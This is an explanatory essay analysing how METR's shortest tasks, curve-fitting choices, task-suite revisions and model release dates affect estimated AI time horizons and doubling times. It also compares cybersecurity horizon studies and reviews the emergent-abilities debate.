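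METR has the questions for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but may no longer have access to the models. OpenAI set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Microsoft, which also sold access to davinci-002, retired it in January 2025. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so METR might still be able to pay for access.

METR could have retested these models before the shutdown, when it introduced its enlarged suite in January 2026, but it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Two versions of GPT-4 that it did retest had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, mainly because the tasks had changed, but the horizons of the three earlier models have not been checked in this way.

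Peters's study is becoming harder to repeat as well. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo and o4-mini, which graded the shell tasks, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and o3 for 11 December. Peters already could not access GPT-4 or the early Claude and Gemini models, which left a gap of more than two years between GPT-3.5 and the next model in his trend. He suggests that AI companies give safety researchers access to archived models.

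METR publishes data from its runs and Peters publishes his logs, so other researchers can refit the curves with a guessing rate without access to the models. But they can't use saved answers to find out how GPT-3 would have responded to a better prompt. They could test an open model of similar age and size instead, but they would again have to assume that it performs like GPT-3.

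## How the shortest tasks shape the fitted curve

Kwa and colleagues designed METR's short tasks, SWAA, to take 2 to 15 seconds, while most of the longer HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. They acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons that fall between the two. They also report a jump in success rates between the two suites, whereas the fitted curve declines smoothly.

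### Horizons that fall in the gap

GPT-3.5 passed 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its horizon lies between the task lengths of the two suites, where METR has few tasks. As a rough estimate, if every SWAA task took five seconds and every HCAST task took ten minutes, the curve through 95% and 1% would have a slope of about 1.6 and cross 50% at 32 seconds.

Hardly any results near 32 seconds support that figure. A model that could do everything up to 20 seconds and nothing longer would have almost the same record as one that could do everything up to three minutes. Their true horizons would differ by a factor of nine, which is more than three doublings, or almost two years of progress at METR's doubling time of 207 days.

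The estimate depends on rare results at the two ends, which are GPT-3.5's few passes on HCAST and its few failures on SWAA. If GPT-3.5 had passed 0.2% of HCAST instead of 1%, the same calculation would give 23 seconds. If it had passed 98% of SWAA instead of 95%, the calculation would give 45 seconds. One per cent of 97 tasks with eight attempts each is about eight passes, and a single easy task that GPT-3.5 passed every time could account for all of them.

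The first GPT-4's horizon is also close to the gap. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes on the enlarged suite, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. GPT-4 passed 23% of the original HCAST tasks, so its results on longer tasks are more informative than GPT-3.5's. But the curve below its horizon still depends mostly on tasks that take a few seconds.

### Is it length or format?

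HCAST tasks are longer than SWAA tasks, and they also require a model to run commands in agent software over many steps instead of giving one answer. The fitted curve's only input is the time rating, so the whole drop in success between the two sets counts as an effect of length.

A model that could answer written questions of any length but could not use tools would pass all of SWAA and fail all of HCAST, so the fit would put its horizon in the gap between their task lengths. Yet it could answer a ten-minute written question and would fail to create an empty file, which takes a person a few seconds. Adding ten-minute written questions to the suite would lengthen its measured horizon without any change in the model. GPT-3 may partly fit this description, given its trouble with the command format.

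An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows that a change in a task's form can outweigh a change in its length. They took an HCAST task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the prompt vaguer. These changes increased the time people needed from 24 minutes to 53. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the average slope of 0.87, the curve predicts that o1's success rate would fall from about 60% to 43%, but it rose from 34% to 50%.

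The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing, and guessed. When the prompt left out that phrase, o1 searched more broadly and found the document more often. This is only one task, so it doesn't show that length is generally a poor guide.

A better test is whether success falls with task length within each suite. The strong overall correlation between human time and success is not enough, because two groups of tasks with very different lengths and success rates would produce one even if length made no difference within either group. The test cannot be run for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on HCAST because they failed almost every task there.

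### What one easy failure costs

The gap matters little for a model with a horizon of several hours, but the model's failures on easy tasks can still change its horizon. METR chooses the curve with the highest log-likelihood, meaning the one under which the model's actual results are most probable. This curve also has the lowest total loss, where a task with predicted success probability p adds −ln(p) if the model passes and −ln(1 − p) if it fails.

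A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds 0.69 to the log loss. At a predicted 99.9%, a failure adds 6.9, ten times as much. A pass at 99.9% adds only 0.001, so correctly predicting an easy pass barely improves the fit.

Suppose a model passes nine of ten very easy tasks. A curve that predicts a 99.9% chance of success on each has a total log loss of about 6.9, compared with about 3.3 for one that predicts 90%. The fitting procedure can lower its predictions for short tasks by shortening the horizon or flattening the slope. Shortening the horizon would worsen the fit on long tasks that the model passes, so the procedure flattens the slope instead. METR notes that this raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

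The procedure uses the success rate on each task, so failing one attempt in eight counts an eighth as much as failing all eight. Tasks from large families also get less weight.

### Better results, shorter horizon

In March 2026, METR tested this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest measured horizon. It changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. Although this only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

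METR's other figures for Opus 4.6 imply that the original 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. The slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95, calculated with the formula for converting between horizons. The two curves predict the following success rates.

| Task length | Real record (12 hours, slope 0.6) | Altered record (9 hours, slope 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
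| 10 minutes | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours, where both predict a success rate of 61%. Beyond that length, the steeper curve falls to 50% sooner, so its horizon is shorter. Results on much longer tasks would constrain the right-hand side of the curve, but METR has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours.

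Changing the short tasks substantially reduced the 50% horizon of only one model, Opus 4.6. METR thinks this is because that model was closest to the edge of the suite. A model with a one-hour horizon has many results on tasks both shorter and longer than an hour, so the curve pivots near the 50% point and a change in slope hardly moves the horizon.

A measure of capability should not fall when a model does better, but a company could in principle lengthen its model's 50% horizon by making it fail a few easy tasks. The effect is small compared with other uncertainties. A fall from 12 hours to 9 is 0.4 of a doubling, or about 54 days of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, mostly because the results depend on which tasks are in the suite.

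### Which short tasks matter for strong models

The tasks under 15 minutes include all of SWAA and many HCAST tasks. METR reports that dropping SWAA entirely moved its horizons by less than 10%. So most of the fall from 12 hours to 9 probably came from failures on HCAST tasks.

A failure on a SWAA task would still affect the fitted curve. If a model fails a three-second task every time, the loss is 5.7 on the flatter curve in the table and 8.8 on the steeper one, which favours the flatter curve by 3.1. METR's weighting reduces this difference to 0.8, because the average SWAA task, with 66 tasks in five families, has a weight of about 0.28. Consistent failure on a ten-minute task in a family of its own makes a difference of 1.2, so one consistently failed SWAA task would flatten the curve about two thirds as much.

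By contrast, passing all 66 SWAA tasks favours the steeper curve by only about 0.1 in total. Strong models pass nearly all of these tasks, so SWAA has little influence on their fitted curves.

### Other curves

METR tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One was to multiply the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the curve always allows at least a 0.5% chance of failure. No failure can then add more than 5.3 to the log loss. This cap greatly reduces the effect of failures on tasks of a few seconds, but does little about failures on ten-minute tasks. For a failure on the three-second task, the unweighted difference in log loss between the two curves shrinks from 3.1 to 0.5, while for the ten-minute task it shrinks only from 1.2 to 1.0.

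Another approach is to use a curve with thicker tails, on which the chance of failure shrinks more slowly as tasks get shorter. METR tried the Cauchy curve, which replaces the sigmoid with 1/2 + arctan(x)/π. At the x where the usual curve predicts a 0.1% chance of failure, the Cauchy curve predicts 4.6%, so a failure adds 3.1 to the log loss instead of 6.9. But the Cauchy curve can predict frequent failures on tasks that strong models almost always pass. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model how long things survive, and treated failure at a task like death at a given age.

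Another remedy keeps the same curve but changes the penalty for errors. Minimising squared errors penalises a failure at a predicted 99.9% chance of success only four times as heavily as one at 50%, rather than ten times. METR also tried methods that assume no particular curve shape, such as a rolling average of success on tasks within a factor of two in length. These would not close the gap, because there are few tasks there to average.

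METR's fourth main option was a single slope for all models. Removing the adjustment for noisy time ratings from METR's published figures makes this option's results for Opus 4.6 comparable with those of three other curves.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Success ceiling of 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
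| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

Adding the ceiling changes the 50% horizon by less than an hour, which fits the evidence that failures on the shortest tasks are not the main cause of Opus 4.6's flat slope. Using a shared slope changes the horizon much more, because a model's failures on easy tasks can no longer flatten its own curve.

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time for each model, fitted the curve to that model's other results and predicted its success on the missing family. Leaving out whole families prevents the fit from using a model's result on one puzzle to predict its result on a near-copy. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, squared error and likelihood. METR concluded that the noise added by estimating a slope for each model outweighs the benefit. METR found that the usual curve, the curve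 with a ceiling and the Weibull curve were close to one another, but did not include the Cauchy curve in that group.

Fixing the slope also prevents better results from shortening the horizon. With a fixed slope, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the predicted and observed numbers of passes are equal, both counted with METR's weights, so turning a failure into a pass can only lengthen the horizon.

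Using a shared slope sets every model's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so the measure could no longer show that one model was more dependable than another with the same 50% horizon. METR's comparison also started with GPT-4, so it is weak evidence that GPT-2 has the same slope, especially since lucky guesses flatten GPT-2's curve. For strong models, the shared slope seems the better choice, with success rates on easy tasks reported separately.

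### The penalty on steep slopes

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own procedure made every curve slightly too flat. It used regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates when data are scarce. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, which made the curves flatter but fit the data somewhat less well. METR calls this a mistake, because there was no good reason to push slopes towards zero. Pushing them towards the average slope would have made more sense, and METR found that predictions on unseen tasks kept improving as it pushed harder. At the limit of this process, every curve has the same slope.

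A flatter curve lowers a weak model's estimated horizon and raises a strong model's. Suppose a weak model passes 20% of one-minute tasks and a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.7, their horizons are 8.3 seconds and 7.2 hours. If the slope falls to 0.6 and those success rates stay the same, the weak model's horizon drops to 6 seconds and the strong model's rises to about 10 hours. This happens because a flatter curve puts the 50% point farther from the measured task length, which is longer than the weak model's horizon but shorter than the strong model's.

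The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It changed earlier models' 50% horizons less, though it had a larger effect on their 80% horizons. The penalty had shortened the weakest models' horizons and lengthened the strongest models', which made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the penalty's strength between 0.01 and 0.2 and reported that the fit to the trend was not sensitive to it. That was a reasonable conclusion about the trend when the best model's horizon was under two hours and METR had much longer tasks. As models approached the longest tasks, the same penalty began to visibly affect their individual horizons.

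### Are new models still run on SWAA?

SWAA is part of METR's current suite of 228 tasks, but METR may no longer run it on new models. Kwa and colleagues break down success rates by suite, and they report SWAA results for the older models but not for o3 or o4-mini. They still report a horizon for o3.

METR's description of how it tests a model also suggests that it skips SWAA. METR says it launches six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in total. Six runs on each of the 162 tasks outside SWAA would be 972, while six runs on all 228 tasks would be 1,368. This is an inference from a round number, and METR does not state it.

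If METR does skip running SWAA on a recent model, it could either fit the curve without SWAA or assume that the model passes every SWAA task, much as it assumed that GPT-2 failed all of HCAST. METR publishes its run data and analysis code in the eval-analysis-public repository. The SWAA rows for a recent model should show which method METR uses, because real attempts would normally have individual run records, while assumed scores would probably be uniform.

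Assuming perfect scores is harmless if the model would pass every task, because those passes favour a steeper slope by only about 0.1. If the model would consistently fail even one three-second task, the assumption would hide a much larger effect. Strong models' results on SWAA suggest that such failures are rare, but the success ceiling is meant to allow for careless errors on trivial tasks. METR could easily test the assumption on each new model, since running 66 one-answer questions takes little compute compared with running tasks that take a person eight hours.

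### What tasks of 15 seconds to 4 minutes would add

Tasks in the gap would help most with models like GPT-3.5. If the slope is known, the information one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time, 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 1%. For GPT-3.5, one task near its horizon would therefore give about as much information as five typical SWAA tasks or 25 typical HCAST tasks.

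New tasks should also separate length from format by presenting the same job as a written question and as an action in the agent software. For instance, a model could be asked which command renames draft.txt to final.txt, or told to rename the file. Either version takes a person perhaps ten seconds, so any difference in success would come from the format. Longer pairs could test both formats at one, two and four minutes. If success in each format fell smoothly with length, the case for a single curve would be much stronger.

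Peters's NL2Bash items already cover much of this range, though most of their ratings are estimates. They all ask for one typed command, so they could show how success changes with task length in a fixed format, but not how tool use affects success.

For strong models, tasks in the gap would mainly measure reliability. They would not replace the missing tasks of more than 30 hours, which METR would need to constrain the curve at long task lengths. Faulty tasks could also do harm, since one wrong stored answer could flatten the curve of every strong model. On the two curves fitted to Opus 4.6, failing a one-minute task that is the only task in its family favours the flatter curve by 2.0, compared with 1.2 for a ten-minute task.

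When METR enlarged its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Any new short tasks would need to be checked for the same faults before METR used them to fit a curve.

Researchers probably can't run new tests on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they would have to run the tasks on open models of similar ability. This would show whether the jump between SWAA and HCAST comes from task length or from the switch to tools, but it would not directly correct the old horizons.

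## What the shortest tasks show about language models from 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI's language models went from failing most of METR's sub-minute tasks to passing nearly all of them. The table lists their success rates and time horizons. METR rounds GPT-2's horizon to two seconds. The webpage *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's original data to a tenth of a second, and its figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 match METR's.

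| Model | Announced | SWAA | HCAST | 50% horizon | Days per doubling since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 40% | not run | 2.4 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds | about 250 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds | about 320 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes | about 115 |

The rows for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from the later models that METR tested in their place.

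### From growth to a ceiling

SWAA scores rose most from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, by 30 points. GPT-4 scored only three points higher than GPT-3.5, or about two more tasks out of 66, but its time horizon was nine times as long, the largest increase on that measure. Nearly all the evidence for that ninefold increase comes from HCAST.

After GPT-4, SWAA scores stopped tracking capability. Every later model that METR ran on the suite scored between 97% and 100%, and their order within that range means little. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had the lowest score, 97%, but passed 30% of HCAST. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on SWAA and passed only 23% of HCAST.

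METR's curve predicts that a set of short tasks will be useful for a little over four years. With the average slope of 0.87, a model's time horizon has to grow by a factor of about 156, or 7.3 doublings, for its success on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%. Each doubling takes 207 days.

SWAA can therefore track only the beginning of the trend. The horizon doubled just under four times from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. It doubled about nine more times by November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, but SWAA scores reflected almost none of that growth.

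### How steady the early growth was

METR describes the time horizon as growing exponentially at a steady rate since 2019, doubling about every seven months. The four models above fit that description on average. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew by a factor of 135 in 1,489 days, which is 7.1 doublings, or one every 210 days.

The individual steps were much less even, at roughly 250, 320 and 115 days per doubling. Growth seems to have slowed after GPT-3 and then nearly tripled in speed. But this pattern depends on GPT-3.5's horizon, which is very uncertain because it falls in the gap between the two suites. If it were 90 seconds instead of 36, the horizon would have doubled every 197 days both before and after GPT-3.5, so the figures don't show whether progress sped up in 2022.

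The date used for GPT-2 also matters. METR dates a model to the day a company first announced it, which for GPT-2 was in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version until November, and Peters uses that release date. METR's choice seems better for tracking what AI could do, because the model already existed in February. November would be the better choice for tracking what the public could use.

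GPT-4's horizon also has two values, because METR revised it from 5.4 minutes on its original suite to 3.5 minutes on the enlarged suite of January 2026. The next table shows how these choices affect the doubling time before GPT-4 and, for comparison, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Each doubling time is calculated from only the first and last model of its period.

| GPT-2's date | Suite used for GPT-4 and later models | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 |
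|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Original | 210 days | 172 days |
| November 2019 | Original | 173 days | 172 days |
| February 2019 | Enlarged | 231 days | 151 days |
| November 2019 | Enlarged | 190 days | 151 days |

The early doubling time is about seven months if one model's disputed release date is taken as February, and about six months if it is taken as November. With the original task suite and the November date, growth was equally fast before and after GPT-4. With the enlarged suite and the February date, growth was about 50% faster after GPT-4. Together, the choices of release date and task suite can make a steady trend look like an accelerating one.

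### What three old models contribute to the trend

METR built SWAA partly to check whether the growth it had seen since 2023 also held earlier. The first version of its 2025 paper reported a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025, compared with 191 days for models from 2023 onwards, measured without SWAA. METR concluded that the recent trend "retrodicts the longer-term trend well", meaning that the line for recent models came close to the older models when extended backwards.

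A later version of the paper, which includes o3, gives figures of 207 and 172 days. In that version, METR wrote that the recent trend "may be faster", though still within the margin of error. The early period looked slow by comparison because of a few more months of strong new models; the evidence about GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not changed.

By November 2025, METR had measured enough models on the original suite to make the comparison clearer. Seventeen of them set a new record on release. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those seventeen horizons gives a doubling time of 196 days, or 165 days without GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Both match METR's published figures. Extending the 165-day line backwards gives the following horizons.

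| Model | Horizon on the extended line | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39 seconds | 36 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 0.35 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The line almost exactly matches GPT-3.5's horizon, but it puts GPT-3's too low by a factor of 3.5 and GPT-2's by a factor of 7. So the signs of slower early growth come from the two models whose horizons were estimated entirely from SWAA. Correcting for GPT-2's lucky guesses would roughly halve its horizon and bring it closer to the line.

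These old models strongly influence the fitted slope because they came out much earlier than the others. In a straight-line fit, a point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average date, and GPT-2 came out about five years before the average for the 17 models.

Even so, errors in the early horizons change the long-run figure only moderately. Repeating the fit with altered data gives these results:

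- Doubling or halving GPT-2's horizon changes the doubling time from 196 days to 205 or 187.
- Doubling or halving all three early horizons changes it to 217 or 179.
- Dating GPT-2 to November 2019 changes it to 184.

The claim that time horizons have doubled about every six or seven months since 2019 holds under all of these changes, but the claim that growth has sped up is more sensitive to them. On the original suite, the second claim depends on a difference of 31 days, and halving the three early horizons would remove more than half of that difference.

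### New tasks, old estimates

METR's revision of January 2026 made the recent trend look much faster and left the long-run trend where it was.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for three models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the enlarged suite comes from what METR calls a hybrid trend, which combines the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. The agreement at 196 days is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because both calculations use the same estimates for the models that most influence the slope.

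The revision mostly changed the middle and end of the series. GPT-4's horizon fell, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes make the second half of the trend steeper but hardly affect the overall slope. METR notes that the hybrid trend fits a straight line slightly less well.

If METR had also rerun the early models, GPT-2's horizon probably would not have changed much, because all 73 tasks that METR added came from HCAST, and GPT-2 would presumably have failed them. GPT-3.5's horizon is less secure because it depends on a handful of HCAST passes, and METR removed or altered many of the original tasks.

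The case for acceleration is stronger on the enlarged suite. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which no longer includes 196 days. Extrapolating back from GPT-4's revised horizon at 131 days per doubling gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.08 seconds. That is too short for anyone to read a question, and no plausible correction for guessing lowers GPT-2's horizon that far. Either growth was slower before 2023 or the two suites measure different things.

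There are good reasons to suspect that the task suites affect the measured trend. The recent doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days when METR changed the tasks, the testing software and the choice of models to retest, although the models themselves did not change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Its confidence intervals account for drawing a fresh set of similar tasks, but not for changing how it selects them. The early models also answered short questions while the later ones mostly worked through software projects, so the kind of task changed at nearly the same point as the pace appeared to change.

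The starting year also affects the estimated doubling time. On the enlarged suite, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and 3.6 minutes for the version released that November. A trend that begins in 2024 leaves out those eight months of almost no growth, which helps explain why its doubling time is 89 days, compared with 131 days for a trend that begins in 2023. METR published these estimates before it corrected its fitting procedure, and the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the doubling time from GPT-4 to that model would lengthen from 151 to 159 days.

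### One model, two horizons in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a second test of how much the early models matter. Peters found in July 2025 that horizons for offensive security tasks had doubled about every five months since 2019. Lyptus Research repeated the work in 2026 and found a much slower long-run trend. The Decoder reports Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

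Peters estimated a doubling time of five months, and METR estimated seven. Over the 67 months between Peters's first and last models, doubling every five months gives about 14 times as much growth as doubling every seven, though Peters thought his figure "almost matches" METR's. The difference between five and 9.8 months is even larger.

Most of the difference comes from GPT-2. Peters plots the early horizons on a chart, and his trend line implies a value for GPT-2. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of about six minutes. Going back 67 months, or 13.4 doublings at five months each, gives about 0.03 seconds. GPT-2's own point may be some way off the line, but the line fits well, so the model's horizon must have been far below one second. In the Lyptus chart that The Decoder reproduces, GPT-2's horizon is about 30 seconds.

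The two studies also differ on recent models, though by far less. Lyptus measured a horizon of about three hours for the best models of February 2026. Its 5.7-month doubling time implies a horizon of roughly 70 minutes for June 2025, about twelve times the six minutes Peters found for that month. At the early end of the trend, the Lyptus estimate is several hundred times the Peters estimate.

Changes in the models, the time ratings or the short tasks could have produced this. Later models cannot explain it, because joining Peters's implied horizon for GPT-2 to Lyptus's three hours would give a doubling time of about four months, faster than either study found.

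Re-rating the long tasks with more realistic times would also have made growth look faster. Peters's reference times came from unusually fast competition teams. Longer times would have raised the horizons of strong models but barely changed GPT-2's, because he scored it as zero on all of those tasks.

If Lyptus had multiplied every rating by the same factor, all the horizons would have grown by that factor and the doubling time would have stayed the same. The longest ratings in the two shell sets rose by factors of about 5 and 11, which is in line with the twelvefold rise in recent models' horizons but explains only a small part of the rise in GPT-2's. The remaining possible explanation is the change in ratings for the shortest tasks.

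Small changes in GPT-2's scores could account for the rest. Peters's shortest tasks are rated at around a second, so a horizon of a few hundredths of a second lies outside the range he tested, and only the slope of the fitted curve determines where it falls. If GPT-2 passed 20% of five-second tasks and the slope were 0.4, its horizon would be 0.16 seconds. If a different prompt or a more lenient grader raised the pass rate to 30%, the horizon would be 0.6 seconds, nearly four times as long. Dropping the quickest tasks, or changing which failures count as zeros, could have a similar effect.

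Peters had planned a follow-up that would use a security professional's time estimates, run each model three to five times, add two sets of tasks based on real software vulnerabilities, and test newer models. If Lyptus kept to that plan, we can't tell from the published doubling times how much each change affected the result. Scoring one set of GPT-2 answers with both the old and the new time estimates would isolate the effect of the estimates.

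Lyptus's evidence of acceleration depends heavily on its 30-second figure for GPT-2's horizon on security tasks. Its doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024 imply that horizons doubled only about every 14 months before 2024. If GPT-2's horizon on security tasks were 2.4 seconds, as it is on METR's tasks, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 6.9 months, much closer to the figure since 2024.

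The comparison also depends on how much computation a study allows each model. Lyptus gave models a budget of two million tokens per task. Raising the budget to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Using the higher figure would shorten the long-run doubling time to about 8.2 months. GPT-2 could not have used a larger budget, because it can only read a short text at once.

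For recent models, the evidence from different groups is more consistent. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon for its own cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, so recent rates are uncertain as well. But these two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, while the estimates for GPT-2 differ by a factor of hundreds.

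### Gradual gains and sudden ones

Four models in four years are too few to show how capability changed between one model and the next. GPT-3's capability on short tasks might have grown steadily as OpenAI trained larger models on more text, or it might have appeared quite suddenly at a certain model size. Researchers debated this question in 2022 and 2023 under the name "emergent abilities".

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one example, short arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

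Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, which required either that the answer match the stored one exactly or that the model give the correct option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters or digits were wrong, its performance improved smoothly with model size.

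Shell commands show how exact matching can create a jump in scores. The median command in NL2Bash has seven tokens. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it fills in one missing token correctly with probability p and writes a whole seven-token command correctly with probability p⁷.

| Chance of getting each token right | Success on one missing token | Success on a seven-token command |
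|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 99%, its success on whole commands barely moves at first and then climbs from 21% to 93% near the end. A researcher who tested only whole commands could easily conclude that the models had suddenly learned to use a shell. CyBashBench tests both single tokens and whole commands, so a researcher could check Peters's logs to see whether the models tested followed this pattern.

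Multiple-choice questions can hide progress in another way, because the score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "run.txt" a probability of 40% and the correct answer, "run.sh", 10%. If training raises "run.sh" to 39% while "run.txt" stays at 40%, the model still scores zero on the question. At 41%, it scores one. These jumps come at different times for different questions, so the average over a whole suite rises more smoothly.

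The jumps still matter despite the argument about scoring. Users have good reason to care whether a whole command is correct, because one with six correct tokens and one wrong flag may delete the wrong files. Schaeffer and colleagues undermined the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, since someone who had tracked the chance of getting each token right could have predicted them.

Time horizons partly account for this effect. Whole commands take people longer to type than single tokens, so they have longer time ratings, and METR's curve already predicts that models will succeed at them later. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate is therefore compatible with either abrupt or slow gains on individual tasks, and the four horizons alone are not enough to tell which occurred.

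Later work suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints. They compared each checkpoint's scores on twelve sets of questions with its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Scores on some sets, such as trivia questions, improved steadily as the loss fell, but scores on others, including the school arithmetic of GSM8K and a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, stayed near chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2 and then began to rise. On the multiple-choice exams, the threshold remained when they used smoother scores based on the probability of the correct answer.

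Successive checkpoints of one model are better evidence of whether ability grows gradually than a comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3, because they share the same design and training data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models for such studies, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. In one experiment, they gave the models simple arithmetic questions and checked whether accuracy was higher for numbers that appeared more often in the training text. This pattern appeared in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but only after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. It was largely absent in smaller models.

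Neither study used tasks with human time ratings, so their results cannot be converted into horizons. CyBashBench could supply the ratings, and the Pythia checkpoints are public. Running CyBashBench's single-token and whole-command tasks on every tenth Pythia checkpoint would show whether a model's horizon grows smoothly during training or stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly.
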